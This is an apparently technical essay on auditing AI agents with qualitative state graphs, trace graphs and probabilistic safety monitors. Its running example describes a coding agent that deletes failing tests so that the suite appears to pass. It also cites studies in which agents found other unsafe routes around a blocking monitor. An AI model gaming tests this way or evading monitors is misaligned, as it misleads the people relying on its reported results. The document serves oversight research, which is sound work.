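Spending suits sign arithmetic. Without refunds it never falls, so adding the changes in several kinds of spending never gives an unknown sign. For the same reason, an auditor learns little from the direction of spending. In the constructed run, spending is rising at every checkpoint after the first, and the useful information comes from the landmarks at 40 and 50 dollars.

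The direction of an error count is more informative than the direction of spending, but the count is also more susceptible to noise. A fall in errors can have more than one cause, so the count needs to be read alongside a total, such as the number of tests or files checked.

Signs can describe changes in access if the levels have a single order, such as no access, read, write and administrator for one folder. *Quantities and Measurements* notes that order may be the only useful relation for some quantities, such as how good a teacher is. Similarly, moving from read to write is an increase in access, but adding two access levels makes no sense. The summary can therefore show the direction of a change in access, but access shouldn't appear in a sum constraint.

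Signs are a poor choice when the size of a single change matters most. Payments of 5 dollars and 5,000 dollars both make spending rise, and only a landmark can distinguish them. Signs also can't describe the wording of a message or the truth of an agent's report, because these don't rise or fall. A yes-or-no label may be enough for some properties like these. Forbus's status abstraction is such a label for physical quantities. It records only whether a quantity is normal.

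## Envisionment: deriving what can happen from a model

Landmarks, signs and constraints describe single states, but together they also determine which states can follow which. A program can follow these transitions to build a graph of every state and transition the model allows. Researchers call this process envisionment. Envisionment needs no recorded run, so an auditor could study the graph before an agent starts work.

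### Every state, or only the reachable ones

De Kleer and Brown's program ENVISION first generates every state that fits the model and then finds the moves between them. This gives a total envisionment. Kuipers's QSIM starts from one state and adds only the states that can follow from it, which gives an attainable envisionment.

A block bouncing on a spring with friction shows the difference between total and attainable envisionments. *Prolegomena to Any Future Qualitative Physics* (Sacks and Doyle, 1992) draws the block's graph using only the signs of its position and velocity, which gives nine states. Eight of them form a ring that the block travels around as it bounces. In the ninth, the block is at rest in the middle. The total envisionment always has all nine states. The attainable envisionment also has all nine if the block starts out pulled to one side, but it has only one if the block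 starts at rest in the middle, because the block then never moves.

A total envisionment needs a fixed set of landmarks because, as Kuipers points out, the program has to list all the states in advance. QSIM can add landmarks as it runs, but De Jong notes that it may then keep producing more and longer behaviors indefinitely. An auditor usually knows how an agent's run starts, so an attainable envisionment is the natural choice. A total envisionment would be more useful if the agent might take over a half-finished job in an unknown condition.

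### How QSIM finds the next state

Kuipers's model of two connected tanks, A and B, shows how QSIM works. A starts full and B starts empty. The model's eight variables include the amount of water in each tank, the pressure in each, the pressure difference, and the flow from A to B. More water means more pressure, and a larger pressure difference means a faster flow. The flow is the rate at which B fills and A empties, and the total amount of water is constant.

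Just after the start, both tanks are partly full, with the level in A falling and the level in B rising. The flow is positive and falling. To find what can happen next, QSIM lists each variable's possible next values separately. The water in B can reach the brim and stop there, reach the brim while still rising, stop at a new level below the brim, or keep rising. No variable has more than four possible next values, so for eight variables QSIM lists at most 32 values at this stage, although these could form up to 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations.

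QSIM then checks each constraint on its own. Because the flow is the rate at which B fills, B can't be steady while the flow is positive, and it can't be rising while the flow is zero. B and the flow have four options each, and QSIM uses this constraint to delete 8 of the 16 pairs.

The next check compares neighboring constraints (those that share a variable). One constraint links the water in A to the pressure in A and allows both to reach zero together. Another makes the pressure in A equal to the pressure in B plus the difference between them. B already has water in it, so its pressure is positive, and the difference has not yet fallen below zero. The pressure in A therefore can't be zero. Both constraints must give that pressure the same value, so QSIM deletes the possibility that A runs empty.

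From the values that survive, QSIM assembles every consistent whole state. Here there are four. One is the same as the current state, so the program drops it. The other three lead to the three behaviors that Kuipers reports:

- The flow stops with both tanks partly full.
- The flow stops at the moment B becomes full.
- B becomes full while water is still flowing into it.

Finally, QSIM applies global filters, which check a whole state or the whole path leading to it. They classify the first two outcomes as equilibria, because nothing is changing any more, and end those paths. In the third outcome, tank B is full and its water level is still rising, so QSIM switches to a different model. In that model B has burst, so no pressure from B opposes the flow out of A, and A drains until it is empty. In other systems, the filters also identify cycles and delete paths that violate conservation of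 energy.

QSIM repeats these steps for each new state. It deletes a state only after proving it inconsistent, so the graph contains every behavior the real system can produce, though it may also contain impossible ones.

### The agent as an unconstrained chooser

Nobody can write constraints like these for a language model's choices. But the software around the model has written rules, such as which tools exist, what each tool changes, which files the agent may edit, and how much it may spend. A modeler can describe those rules and assume only that the agent may take any permitted action at any time.

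The closest precedent, *Introducing Actions into Qualitative Simulation* (Forbus, 1988), adds an agent's possible actions to an envisionment of a physical system. Each action has a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. For example, moving a pot to the stove makes "the pot is on the stove" true and "the pot is on the table" false. To find the result of an action, the program looks for states that fit the new facts. It prefers states that don't require any quantity to jump, and among those, it picks the ones that have most in common with the state before the action. Some actions still have several possible results. For example, if somebody opens the relief valve on a boiler that is still making steam, the pressure may rise, fall or stay the same.

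Forbus tried this on a kitchen with a table, a faucet, a stove and a pot, where the goal was to boil water. The graph had 244 states and 1,054 moves, 78 from physics and 976 from the agent's actions. The worst-case estimate was 307,200 states, but most of those combinations were inconsistent.

The same approach works for the software repair in the constructed run. Suppose the harness enforces the cap, every action costs something, and the agent may edit any file. Edits can then raise or lower the number of failing tests and the total number of tests. If we ignore directions of change, the agent can reach 49 of the 72 possible combinations. These are the starting state and 48 others, which combine four magnitudes for failing tests, three for total tests, and four for spending between zero and the cap.

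Now suppose the agent can't change how many tests there are. The total stays at 300, and the agent can reach only 17 combinations, none of which has a missing test. An auditor could compare the two graphs before the run and see that permission to edit the tests makes the bad ending possible.

This conclusion depends on modeling the permissions correctly. If the harness protects the test files but the agent can edit a configuration file that selects which tests to run, the total can still fall, and the graph with 17 states is wrong. An agent with a command line has many such indirect routes.

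Some evidence supports the cautious assumption that an agent could do anything it is allowed to do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safe behavior in agents. In one of these studies, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions on simulated customer-service tasks. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A model that allowed only the obvious route to a bad outcome would have missed those. This is a single result, and the reviewers rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

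The review also suggests that writing the model will be difficult. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, and only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning. For now, a person would have to write the description of the tools and permissions, or at least check it carefully.

### When variables jump

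QSIM's lists of possible next values come from the intermediate value theorem and the mean value theorem, which apply to quantities that change smoothly. For example, water that rises from below the brim to above it must at some moment be exactly at the brim. An agent's variables don't change smoothly. In the constructed run, spending goes from 31 dollars at one checkpoint to 41 at the next, and no checkpoint shows it at 40.

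The graph therefore needs more arrows. Suppose the harness doesn't enforce the spending cap, so spending can take any of its six magnitudes, from 0 to above 50. If spending changed continuously, it could only move up from each magnitude to the next, which gives 5 possible upward moves. If it can jump, it can move from any magnitude to any higher one, which gives 15. In general, n ordered magnitudes have n − 1 upward moves under continuity and n(n − 1)/2 with jumps.

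The loss of precision is larger when several variables can jump at once. At step 210 of the constructed run, some tests still fail, the total is 300, and spending is between 0 and 40 dollars. Under continuity, failing tests would have three possible next magnitudes, total tests three, and spending two (counting no change), which gives 18 combinations. With jumps, 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 of the 72 combinations are possible. The graph excludes only those in which spending returns to zero.

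If spending were continuous, every path to the 50-dollar cap would pass through the warning level of 40 dollars, giving somebody a chance to step in. But spending can jump, so one expensive call could take it from 39 dollars to 51. The extra arrows belong in the graph because a real agent could make that call.

Knowing the largest possible jump recovers some of the precision. If no action costs more than 5 dollars and there is a checkpoint after every action, spending can't go from below 40 directly to 50 or more. Only 7 of the 15 upward moves are then possible. This works only if the harness enforces the 5-dollar limit and the checkpoints are much closer together than in the constructed run, where spending rises by as much as 10 dollars between readings.

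QSIM allows jumps when it switches between models, as it does when tank B bursts. A modeler could treat every tool call as such a switch. Forbus also let actions break continuity where necessary. When somebody opens a valve on a boiler, the pressure can go from rising to falling with no steady moment in between. In his kitchen example, though, the water went on heating whether or not the agent did anything, and the continuity rules still applied to that part of the graph. Much less changes by itself in a software project.

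Some things change without the agent. Background jobs finish, commands time out, and other people edit the same files. Forbus compared planning in his graphs to a game in which the agent controls the actions and Nature controls everything else. A model of an agent's environment also needs to include the changes the agent doesn't control, or an auditor might blame the agent for deleting a test that a colleague deleted.

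### Graphs that grow too large

Forbus expected his method to work best when the physics is complicated but few actions are possible, as in a power plant, where operators mostly flip switches and open or close valves. He thought robot planning was the worst kind of task, because the graph needs a location for every object that can move. A coding agent that can change thousands of files poses a similar problem, so its graph stays manageable only if the abstraction map leaves out nearly everything about those files.

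Even with few variables, two kinds of branching can produce a huge number of behaviors. One is chatter, which happens when the model doesn't determine a variable's direction of change. In De Jong's example of a weight on a spring with friction, there are points in the motion where the model doesn't determine whether the acceleration is rising, steady or falling, so QSIM keeps branching on all three.

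Chatter is normal for an agent that may do anything, because any edit could repair a test or break one. If the number of failing tests stays between 0 and 12 for ten checkpoints, its direction of change can follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. A tree that lists each behavior separately needs a branch for every sequence, while a graph that merges identical states needs only three nodes, with arrows between all of them.

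Clancy and Kuipers developed a remedy for chatter that finds the chattering states and replaces them with one state whose direction is unspecified, keeping the arrows into and out of the group. In the constructed run, this would merge the checkpoints at steps 90, 150 and 210 into a single state in which some tests fail. An auditor could then no longer see that the repairs stalled at step 150. That may not matter for checking permissions, but it would matter for finding out when the agent got stuck.

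The other kind of branching comes from events whose order the model doesn't determine. De Jong's example is a tank that fills two lower tanks. Either lower tank may settle first, or both may settle at once, and QSIM creates a separate behavior for each case. Three such events have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541. An agent could update the documentation, install a package and repair a test in any order with the same result.

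One remedy is to combine all the paths that differ only in the order of events. Another is to split the model into parts and simulate each separately, considering the connections between them only where necessary. For the constructed run, a modeler could use one graph for the tests, with 12 combinations of magnitudes, and another for spending, with 6, for a total of 18 nodes instead of 72. But the two graphs would no longer show whether spending crossed the warning level before or after the tests disappeared. Some audits also need to check the order of events. For example, a customer-service agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes the account, so a summary can't treat those two events as interchangeable.

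An auditor with a specific question can also avoid generating most of the graph. TeQSIM, an extension of QSIM that Kuipers describes, accepts statements about the order and timing of events and generates only the behaviors that satisfy them. For example, an auditor could ask only for runs in which the total number of tests falls after spending passes 40 dollars.

Researchers disagree about how much these remedies help. Kuipers wrote in 2001 that merging chatter and splitting models had, in principle, eliminated the problem of intractable branching. De Jong thought in 2004 that such techniques could reduce the problem but that large systems would remain difficult without numerical information. De Jong's view seems more likely to hold for agents. Both techniques remove distinctions that don't matter to the modeler, but an agent that is free to choose its actions can also behave in many ways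 with differences that do matter.

### Did the method ever work on more than simple systems?

In 1992, *Computational Intelligence* published Sacks and Doyle's attack on the whole approach, with replies from researchers in the field. Sacks and Doyle wrote that after fifteen years of work, the approach could successfully analyze "only a handful of simple systems". In a collection of 55 papers, they found 37 worked examples with equations. After they merged redundant functions, 30 of the 37 reduced to three equations, and 5 more involved no change over time. Mathematicians had fully analyzed all of these equations before artificial intelligence existed.

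The two tanks are one of the 30. Let b be the amount of water in B and T the total, so that A contains T − b. The more water B has, the less A has, which makes the pressure difference smaller and the flow slower. The whole model therefore reduces to

db/dt = f(b)

where all we know about f is that it decreases as b grows. Sacks and Doyle leave out the tanks' brims, and in their version the water simply moves to its equilibrium level and stays there.

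Sacks and Doyle also argued that the method doesn't address what scientists and engineers mostly want to know, which is where a system ends up. For example, the ring of states for the block on a spring doesn't show whether the bouncing dies out. They said experts get better answers by guessing a specific equation, testing it against observations and revising it, and they recommended that the field automate that kind of expertise.

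Forbus (1991), in *The Physics of Futures Past*, replied that the survey was biased. It excluded papers that didn't print their equations, and conference papers rarely describe large examples in detail, so it left out models of refrigerators and steam plants. It also omitted QUAL, a program that had analyzed hundreds of circuits. Predicting behavior had never been the field's only goal. Much of the work was on building a model from a description of the physical parts, which the survey did not measure.

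He also gave an example in which the qualitative approach did better than an established one. Manufacturers harden composite parts in a furnace, which has to stay fairly cool while the parts give off gas. The usual statistical controllers followed a heating schedule engineers had worked out in advance. A controller with a qualitative description of the process could detect when the gas stopped and then turn up the heat. It hardened the parts faster and produced fewer defective ones.

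*Narrow views, old talks, new beginnings* (Williams, Shirley and colleagues, 1992) also set out to clarify the field's goals and describe its main research efforts. In an afterword, Sacks and Doyle said they had never meant to reduce the field to prediction. They still held that the shared method couldn't express many important distinctions, and that building on it would probably slow progress. De Jong's later review lists applications beyond tanks and springs, to physiology, chemical plants, steel bridges and gene networks. But he agreed that the method's main problems were hard to solve within the method itself, and he favored combining it with numerical information and the mathematics of dynamic systems.

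The mathematics that Sacks and Doyle recommended is of little use for agents, because there is no differential equation to analyze. Adding numbers to the model helps, as the 5-dollar limit on each action shows. Their complaint about small examples also applies here, since the constructed run has only three variables.

Forbus's defense of ambiguity is more relevant to auditing. He compared an envisionment to a grammar. A grammar of English determines which sentences are legal without predicting the next word. Similarly, a program can take a series of measurements and look for a path through the graph that explains them. An auditor could test an agent's log this way. If the log matched no path, then the log was faulty, the model was wrong or a permission had failed. But if the model lets the agent take any permitted action, nearly every log will match some path. The constructed run matches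 one as long as the agent has permission to edit the tests.

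## Building state graphs from recorded runs

Envisionment needs a model of what the agent may do, and for most agents nobody has written one. Logs are much easier to get, and a trace graph is a graph of states and moves built from them. Its arrows show moves that at least one run has made, while the arrows of an envisionment show moves that a model allows.

### The graph of the constructed run

Building a trace graph requires choosing the labels that describe each point of a run and a rule for when two points share a node. For the constructed run, the abstraction map determines both, and checkpoints with the same qualitative state share a node. The run visits six states, q0 to q5, and returns once to q2, so its graph has six nodes and six edges.

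| Edge | Steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| q0 → q1 | 0 to 40 | Spending starts |
| q1 → q2 | 40 to 90 | Failures start to fall |
| q2 → q3 | 90 to 150 | Repairs stall |
| q3 → q2 | 150 to 210 | Repairs resume |
| q2 → q4 | 210 to 260 | Failures reach zero, the total drops below 300, spending passes 40 dollars |
| q4 → q5 | 260 to 300 | The test counts stop changing |

The edges between q2 and q3 form a cycle, in which the agent repairs some tests, gets stuck and starts repairing again. It leaves the cycle by the edge to q4, where the tests disappear.

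For a single run, this barely shortens the record, since seven checkpoints become six nodes. The graph is more useful when it combines several runs. Suppose a second agent repairs all 12 tests honestly for 38 dollars, following the path q0, q1, q2, q2, q6, q7. In q6, failures have just reached zero and all 300 tests remain. In q7, only spending is changing. The combined graph has eight nodes and nine edges, and the two runs separate at q2, where one edge leads to deleted tests and another to a real repair. With a hundred runs, an auditor could use the counts on those two edges to see how often each ending occurred and which logs to open.

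### Labels from rules and labels from a language model

Most existing systems build their graphs from labels for the agent's actions instead of landmarks and directions of change. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each message in a log to one label by fixed rules. If the message calls a tool, the label is usually the tool's name. Otherwise the label comes from an action tag or a command, or, if there is neither, from the sender and the type of content. Their twelve public datasets cover customer service, coding, web browsing and other work, and each needs between 6 and 42 labels. For SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, they first sorted 175 different commands into seven groups such as "search", "edit" and "execute".

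*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps more detail in a graph called Graphectory. Each label includes the action and its arguments, so opening two different files counts as two different actions. Each action also has a phase: localization (finding the bug), patching or validation. The phase can depend on context. For example, a test counts as localization if the agent runs it before changing any code, and as validation if the agent runs it afterwards.

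These rules would mislabel the deletion in the constructed run because they treat any edit to a test file after the first patch as validation. If an agent used its editing tool to remove four failing tests, that edit would be labeled "validation", and the run would count as following the recommended plan of localizing, patching and validating.

*ATLAS* uses a language model to create the labels in three stages. First, the model reads the runs in batches and proposes categories for the actions and for their results. A result's category describes how useful it was and what it concerned. The model then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it rereads each run and gives every step a pair of labels from the merged list. The program marks the last step as a success or a failure.

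Labels invented by a model suit the task, and nobody has to write rules for each tool. But two tasks can have different lists of labels, which makes their graphs hard to compare. The labeling model may also miss a distinction that matters to an auditor. In the ATLAS experiments, the same model ran the agent and labeled its runs, so it could have missed the same things in both roles.

A fixed vocabulary avoids the problem of different lists. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* presents one called Act-ONOMY, with 10 actions (such as planning and retrieval), 46 subactions and 120 narrower categories. The researchers developed it from 565 descriptions of agent behavior in 20 papers. Two of them independently labeled 20 new sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A language model's agreement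 with the main human coder was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for subactions. The sentences came from research papers, which are less messy than agents' logs.

Act-ONOMY produces counts of labels, not graphs, and these counts can be used to compare agents. In samples of 100 runs each, "executing" made up 29.5 percent of the labels for SWE-agent and 17.3 percent for HyperAgent, another system that repairs software. The two samples may have contained different issues, so the agents' designs don't necessarily explain the gap. When no subaction or narrower category fits, the labeling program can propose a new one, while the ten main actions are meant to stay stable. A trace graph could use the same arrangement, with a few stable labels for comparing runs and more specific ones for each task.

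### States made of yes-or-no statements

Predicate abstraction describes the situation instead of the latest action. Its author writes a list of statements, called predicates, that are each true or false of any concrete state s. The abstract state is the list of answers:

α(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₙ(s))

where φᵢ(s) is 1 if statement i is true of s and 0 if it is false. With n statements there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states.

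*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a safety monitor for agents. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor needs three statements for this rule: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away for at least ten minutes. An expert also lists moves that can't happen, such as a car reaching its destination after it has crashed. Describing the household tasks took about 200 lines of code.

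This is the closest of these designs to a qualitative state, because its statements can express landmarks. Five statements can distinguish the six magnitudes of spending in the constructed run: spending is above 0, at least 40, above 40, at least 50, and above 50. Only six of the 32 combinations of true and false are possible. A statement can also express a direction of change, such as "the total number of tests has fallen since the last checkpoint", as long as the concrete state includes the previous reading.

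ProbGuard takes its statements from the safety rules it has to enforce. This keeps the list short, but the graph leaves out anything the rules don't cover. If nobody had thought of a rule against deleting tests, the monitor would have no statement about the total number of tests.

### When two points become one node

ATLAS and Cho et al. both begin by arranging the labeled runs in a prefix tree, where runs that start with the same labels share a branch until they differ. The tree contains every run exactly, but it is far too large to read. RPNI, a standard learning algorithm, shrinks the tree by merging states. It had no examples of forbidden runs to guide the merging, and its graph for the SWE-agent data still had 59,510 states when the algorithm reached its two-minute limit.

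Cho and colleagues then merge all nodes reached by the same label. In their example, an agent receives a message from a user, searches, edits, searches again and executes something. The two searches become one node, so the path from search to edit and back becomes a loop. Finally, the program deletes any move that occurs only once in all the runs, unless it is the only way out of its node. A serious violation may also occur only once, so this step could delete it. The graph always has one node per label plus a starting node, so there are 25 nodes for SWE-agent and 7 to 43 across the twelve datasets.

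A node in this graph therefore records nothing about the past except the last action. As Cho and colleagues point out, the graph predicts the next step almost exactly as well as a simple table of which action follows which. In the SWE-agent data, knowing the last action still removes about half the uncertainty about the next one, reducing it from 2.16 bits to 1.06 (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). Knowing the last two actions reduces it to 0.80, but a node that records only the last action can't hold that extra information.

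ATLAS uses an older algorithm, Alergia, which also considers what comes next. It merges two nodes only if the same continuations follow both at similar rates, allowing for chance. A search that usually leads to an edit can stay separate from one that usually leads to the agent giving up. Alergia produces a Markov chain, a graph with a probability on each arrow, in which the next move depends only on the current node.

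In one of these chains, the agent finished the task immediately in 30 percent of the cases where it had found what it needed, and explored further first in the rest. A single log couldn't have shown how common this extra exploration was. But ATLAS learned each chain from only 20 runs of at most 20 turns. A chain with 57 states therefore has an average of at most about seven turns per state, and many of its probabilities are based on a handful of observations.

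Cho and colleagues tested Alergia on their own labels. It produced 35 states for SWE-agent and 149 for WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, while their method produced 25 for each. On eight of nine datasets, the smaller graphs better predicted which runs would fail. They attribute this to the larger graphs having fewer observations per state. A graph whose states encode more of the past therefore needs to be built from more runs.

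In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) automatically group steps into nodes by features such as tool type and error code. They also test whether a Markov chain suits the data, partly by checking whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions of the next. If it does, the nodes leave out something that affects what happens next. On seven controlled sets of runs, the chain's estimate of the share of runs that succeed within a given number of steps was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. They have not yet validated the method on the raw logs of the main coding and customer-service benchmarks.

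Graphectory merges much less, combining only exact repeats of an action. Each arrow in the sequence keeps its step number, so a reader can still reconstruct the order of the run.

| Design | Input | Labels | Points that share a node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 184 to 8,337 runs per dataset | Names of tools and actions, by rule | Same last label | State machine with a count on each move |
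| *ATLAS* | 20 runs per task | Action and result categories from a language model | Same labels and similar continuations | Markov chain |
| Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | 30 runs per task or scenario | Yes-or-no statements from an expert | Same answers | Markov chain and a probability of staying safe |
| Liu and colleagues | One coding run per graph | Action with arguments, plus a phase by rule | Same action with the same arguments | Graph of the run and a string of phases |

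### How much shorter the record becomes

Graphectory has the clearest figures on compression. Liu and colleagues ran two coding harnesses, each with four language models, on 500 real software issues. Of the 4,000 attempts, 3,973 left a usable log. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports that these logs average 35,664 lines, while the graphs built from them average only 34.53 nodes and 49.60 edges. For Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, the logs average 144,587 lines and the graphs 46.49 nodes.

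Most of this reduction comes from showing each action as a single node and hiding its text. Merging repeated actions makes the graphs only about 15 percent smaller on average. Each node links to the agent's reasoning, the full command and its output, so an auditor can use the graph as an index to the log.

The string of phases is even shorter. Liu and colleagues compare two agents that fixed the same bug in Django, a web framework. The first agent's string is L₅P₅LPV, meaning five localization steps, five patching steps, one more of each, and a validation step. The second agent's string is L₆P, which has no validation step. Both runs count as successes, but the strings show that only the first agent tested its patch.

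*ATLAS* shrinks its graphs further after learning them. One method reduced the chain with 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success and removing loops. This helps explain how the agent succeeds, but it removes the failed attempts, which an auditor may care about more. A second method keeps the most likely moves and merges groups of states that can all reach one another. It reduced a chain with 41 states to 7, but it also merged a step that mattered for success into a group of states that mostly contain exploration.

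### Predicting which runs will fail

A graph built from many runs can also help rank them, so an auditor reads the most suspicious first. Cho and colleagues replay each run through the graph and record how often it visits each node, how long the messages there are, how many errors occur, and how unusual its moves are. They then train a classifier on runs with known outcomes. They score it by AUROC, which here is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one; guessing would give 0.5.

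Scores ranged from 0.703, on a synthetic set of coding tasks, to 0.941, on simulated customer service for a telephone company. On ATBench, where the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the score was 0.894. Checking how much of a run the graph could replay was useless, scoring about 0.5, because failed runs mostly contain the same moves as successful ones.

It is less clear how much of the success is due to the graph. On the SWE-agent data, the score was 0.799 with features from the graph and 0.720 with simpler statistics such as length and action counts. But when Cho and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier a fuller set of non-graph features, the gap narrowed to 0.813 against 0.793. Much of the useful information is in message lengths and error rates, which a picture of the graph wouldn't show.

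They also tried a simple live monitor that looks for runs stuck in loops. It flagged failing SWE-agent runs about a third of the way through, with an F1 score of 0.904. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that fail with the share of failing runs that get flagged. Flagging every run would score slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84.3 percent of the SWE-agent runs fail.

Loops aren't a reliable warning sign either. Failed SWE-agent runs averaged 54.8 loops and successful ones 25.3, but on WebArena successful runs averaged more loops than failed ones, 9.9 to 6.4. In the constructed run, the cycle between q2 and q3 is harmless, and the problem starts when the agent leaves it.

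Most of these classifiers learn from whether the agent completed its task. If a benchmark checked only that no test fails, it would count the constructed run as a success, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn to rate similar runs as good.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that checks the graph during a run and sends the agent a message if, for example, it seems stuck in one phase. The monitor also blocks the agent from submitting an untested patch. They tried this on 86 tasks where every earlier SWE-agent run had shown problems. With the monitor, 94.1 percent of the new runs were free of such problems, and the rate of solved issues rose by 11.9 percent on average. The rise in solved issues is more persuasive, because the other result depends on the method's own definition of a problem.

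### Warnings before something unsafe happens

ProbGuard uses its graph to estimate how likely a run is to stay safe. Let p(s) be the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for a state in which the run has ended safely. For every other state, it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · p(s′)

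The monitor steps in when p(s) falls below a chosen threshold.

Suppose a robot has the stove on. In the kitchen, it is equally likely to turn the stove off and finish or to walk out. Once outside, it comes back in time with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays away too long. If k is the probability of staying safe from inside the kitchen and h the probability from the hall, then

k = 0.5 + 0.5h  and  h = 0.6k

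which gives k ≈ 0.71 and h ≈ 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor intervenes when the robot walks out. With a threshold of 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, so the robot may never cook anything.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments. One set used a driving simulator whose cars run on neural networks and handwritten rules, without a language model. Across seven dangerous scenarios, a threshold of 0.3 gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, with no false alarms in a separate set of safe scenarios. With a threshold of 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

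The other set used a language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini, on simulated household tasks. When the estimate fell below the threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

| Monitor | Unsafe behavior | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
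| Stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevented nearly all unsafe behavior, largely because it stopped the agent from doing much. Warning the agent works better when completing the tasks matters. With warnings, the agent completed about as many tasks as when it was stopped at a threshold of 0.3, with half the unsafe behavior. Each warning included the rule at risk, the current state and the reason for the alarm, which would be just as useful to a human supervisor. The chains came from only 30 runs per task, far fewer than a formal guarantee would require.

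Cho and colleagues compared their method with their own version of ProbGuard on five datasets. Their method had an average AUROC of 0.817, and ProbGuard had 0.641. Those datasets had no safety statements, so the researchers used the last action as ProbGuard's state. The comparison suggests that ProbGuard's calculation does poorly with action labels, but it doesn't test the calculation with the expert statements it was designed for.

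### What these graphs share with envisionment

An auditor can also test a new log against a trace graph, because a run is a path through either kind of graph. Cho and colleagues' graphs are selective enough for this. On their eight labeled sets of real runs, the graphs rejected every random sequence of actions and at least 99.9 percent of real sequences whose actions had been shuffled.

They also built one graph from the customer-service runs of four language models, and it could replay each model's runs in full. They concluded that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the graph more than the choice of model does. This fits the approach to envisionment in which a modeler describes the harness and leaves the agent's choices open.

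A missing arrow in an envisionment, however, means that the move is impossible under the model, while in a trace graph it may only mean that no recorded run has made the move yet. For example, an envisionment of the software repair would include the deletion of tests even if no agent had tried it, as long as the modeler knew that the agent could edit them. The deletion would be missing from a trace graph built only from honest runs.

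Labels based on actions also lose the information that the qualitative states were meant to capture. Suppose the agent in the constructed run alternates between editing files and running tests, then submits its work. The method of Cho and colleagues would give this run a graph with four nodes: start, edit, run tests and submit. Deleting the four tests counts as another edit, so the honest run would have the same graph. The graph has no quantities, and therefore no landmarks or directions, so an auditor can't use it to check whether failing and passing tests still add up to the total.

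ProbGuard's statements could include these quantities, but someone has to choose them and the harness has to record them, whereas tool names are already in almost every log.

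## Soundness: what a graph can prove about an agent

A graph is sound if it contains every move that can happen. Only then does a missing arrow show that a move is impossible. A theorem guarantees that QSIM's graphs of physical systems are sound. The soundness of an agent's graph depends on how well somebody has described the tools and permissions or, if the graph is built from traces, on how many runs it includes.

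### The coverage theorem

Kuipers calls this result the Guaranteed Coverage Theorem. For every ordinary differential equation that fits the qualitative model, the graph contains a path describing each solution that begins in the given starting state. In the example of the two connected tanks, the water must therefore follow one of the three behaviors in the graph, whatever the tanks' shapes and sizes.

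The proof goes one state at a time. Suppose the graph is correct up to some moment. QSIM lists every value that each variable could take next, so its lists include the real next values. It deletes a combination of values only after proving it inconsistent with the model. If the model is correct, the real next state is consistent with it, so QSIM never deletes that state. The same argument then applies to each later state.

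The lists of next values come from theorems about smooth functions, so this proof doesn't apply to an agent whose variables jump. The theorems in *Proving properties of continuous systems* (Shults and Kuipers, 1997) also exclude switches between models, although the paper says they could be extended to include them. A modeler who treats every tool call as a switch therefore can't rely on the published theorems alone.

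A graph of an agent's possible runs needs its own argument. Let α be the abstraction map. Two conditions are enough:

- The graph contains α(s₀), the qualitative state in which the run starts.
- Whenever a run can go from a concrete state s at one checkpoint to s′ at the next, the graph has an arrow from α(s) to α(s′).

Every possible run is then a path through the graph, by the same step-by-step reasoning. The second condition is the hard one to establish, because the modeler has to go through every tool, permission and outside event that can change a variable, and the condition can fail if even one command is missed.

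### Different meanings of "sound" and "complete"

Neighboring fields use these two words differently, which makes it easy to claim too much for a method.

| Field | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative simulation | No real behavior is missing from the graph | Every behavior in the graph can really occur |
| Abstract interpretation | The analysis misses no real violation | The abstraction causes no false alarms |
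| Abstraction of planning domains | Every possible version of the detailed world has a matching abstract version | Every possible version of the abstract world has a matching detailed version |

Usage varies even within one field. Kuipers describes QSIM's output as a "provably complete set of possible behaviors", meaning that no possible behavior is missing.

Abstract interpretation analyzes a program using simplified values, such as ranges, in place of exact ones. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a small model of a car at a traffic light. The simplified analysis correctly shows that the car never drives on red. But it also reports that the car might not be driving one step after a green light, which never happens in the full model. Like QSIM's graphs, the analysis is sound but not complete.

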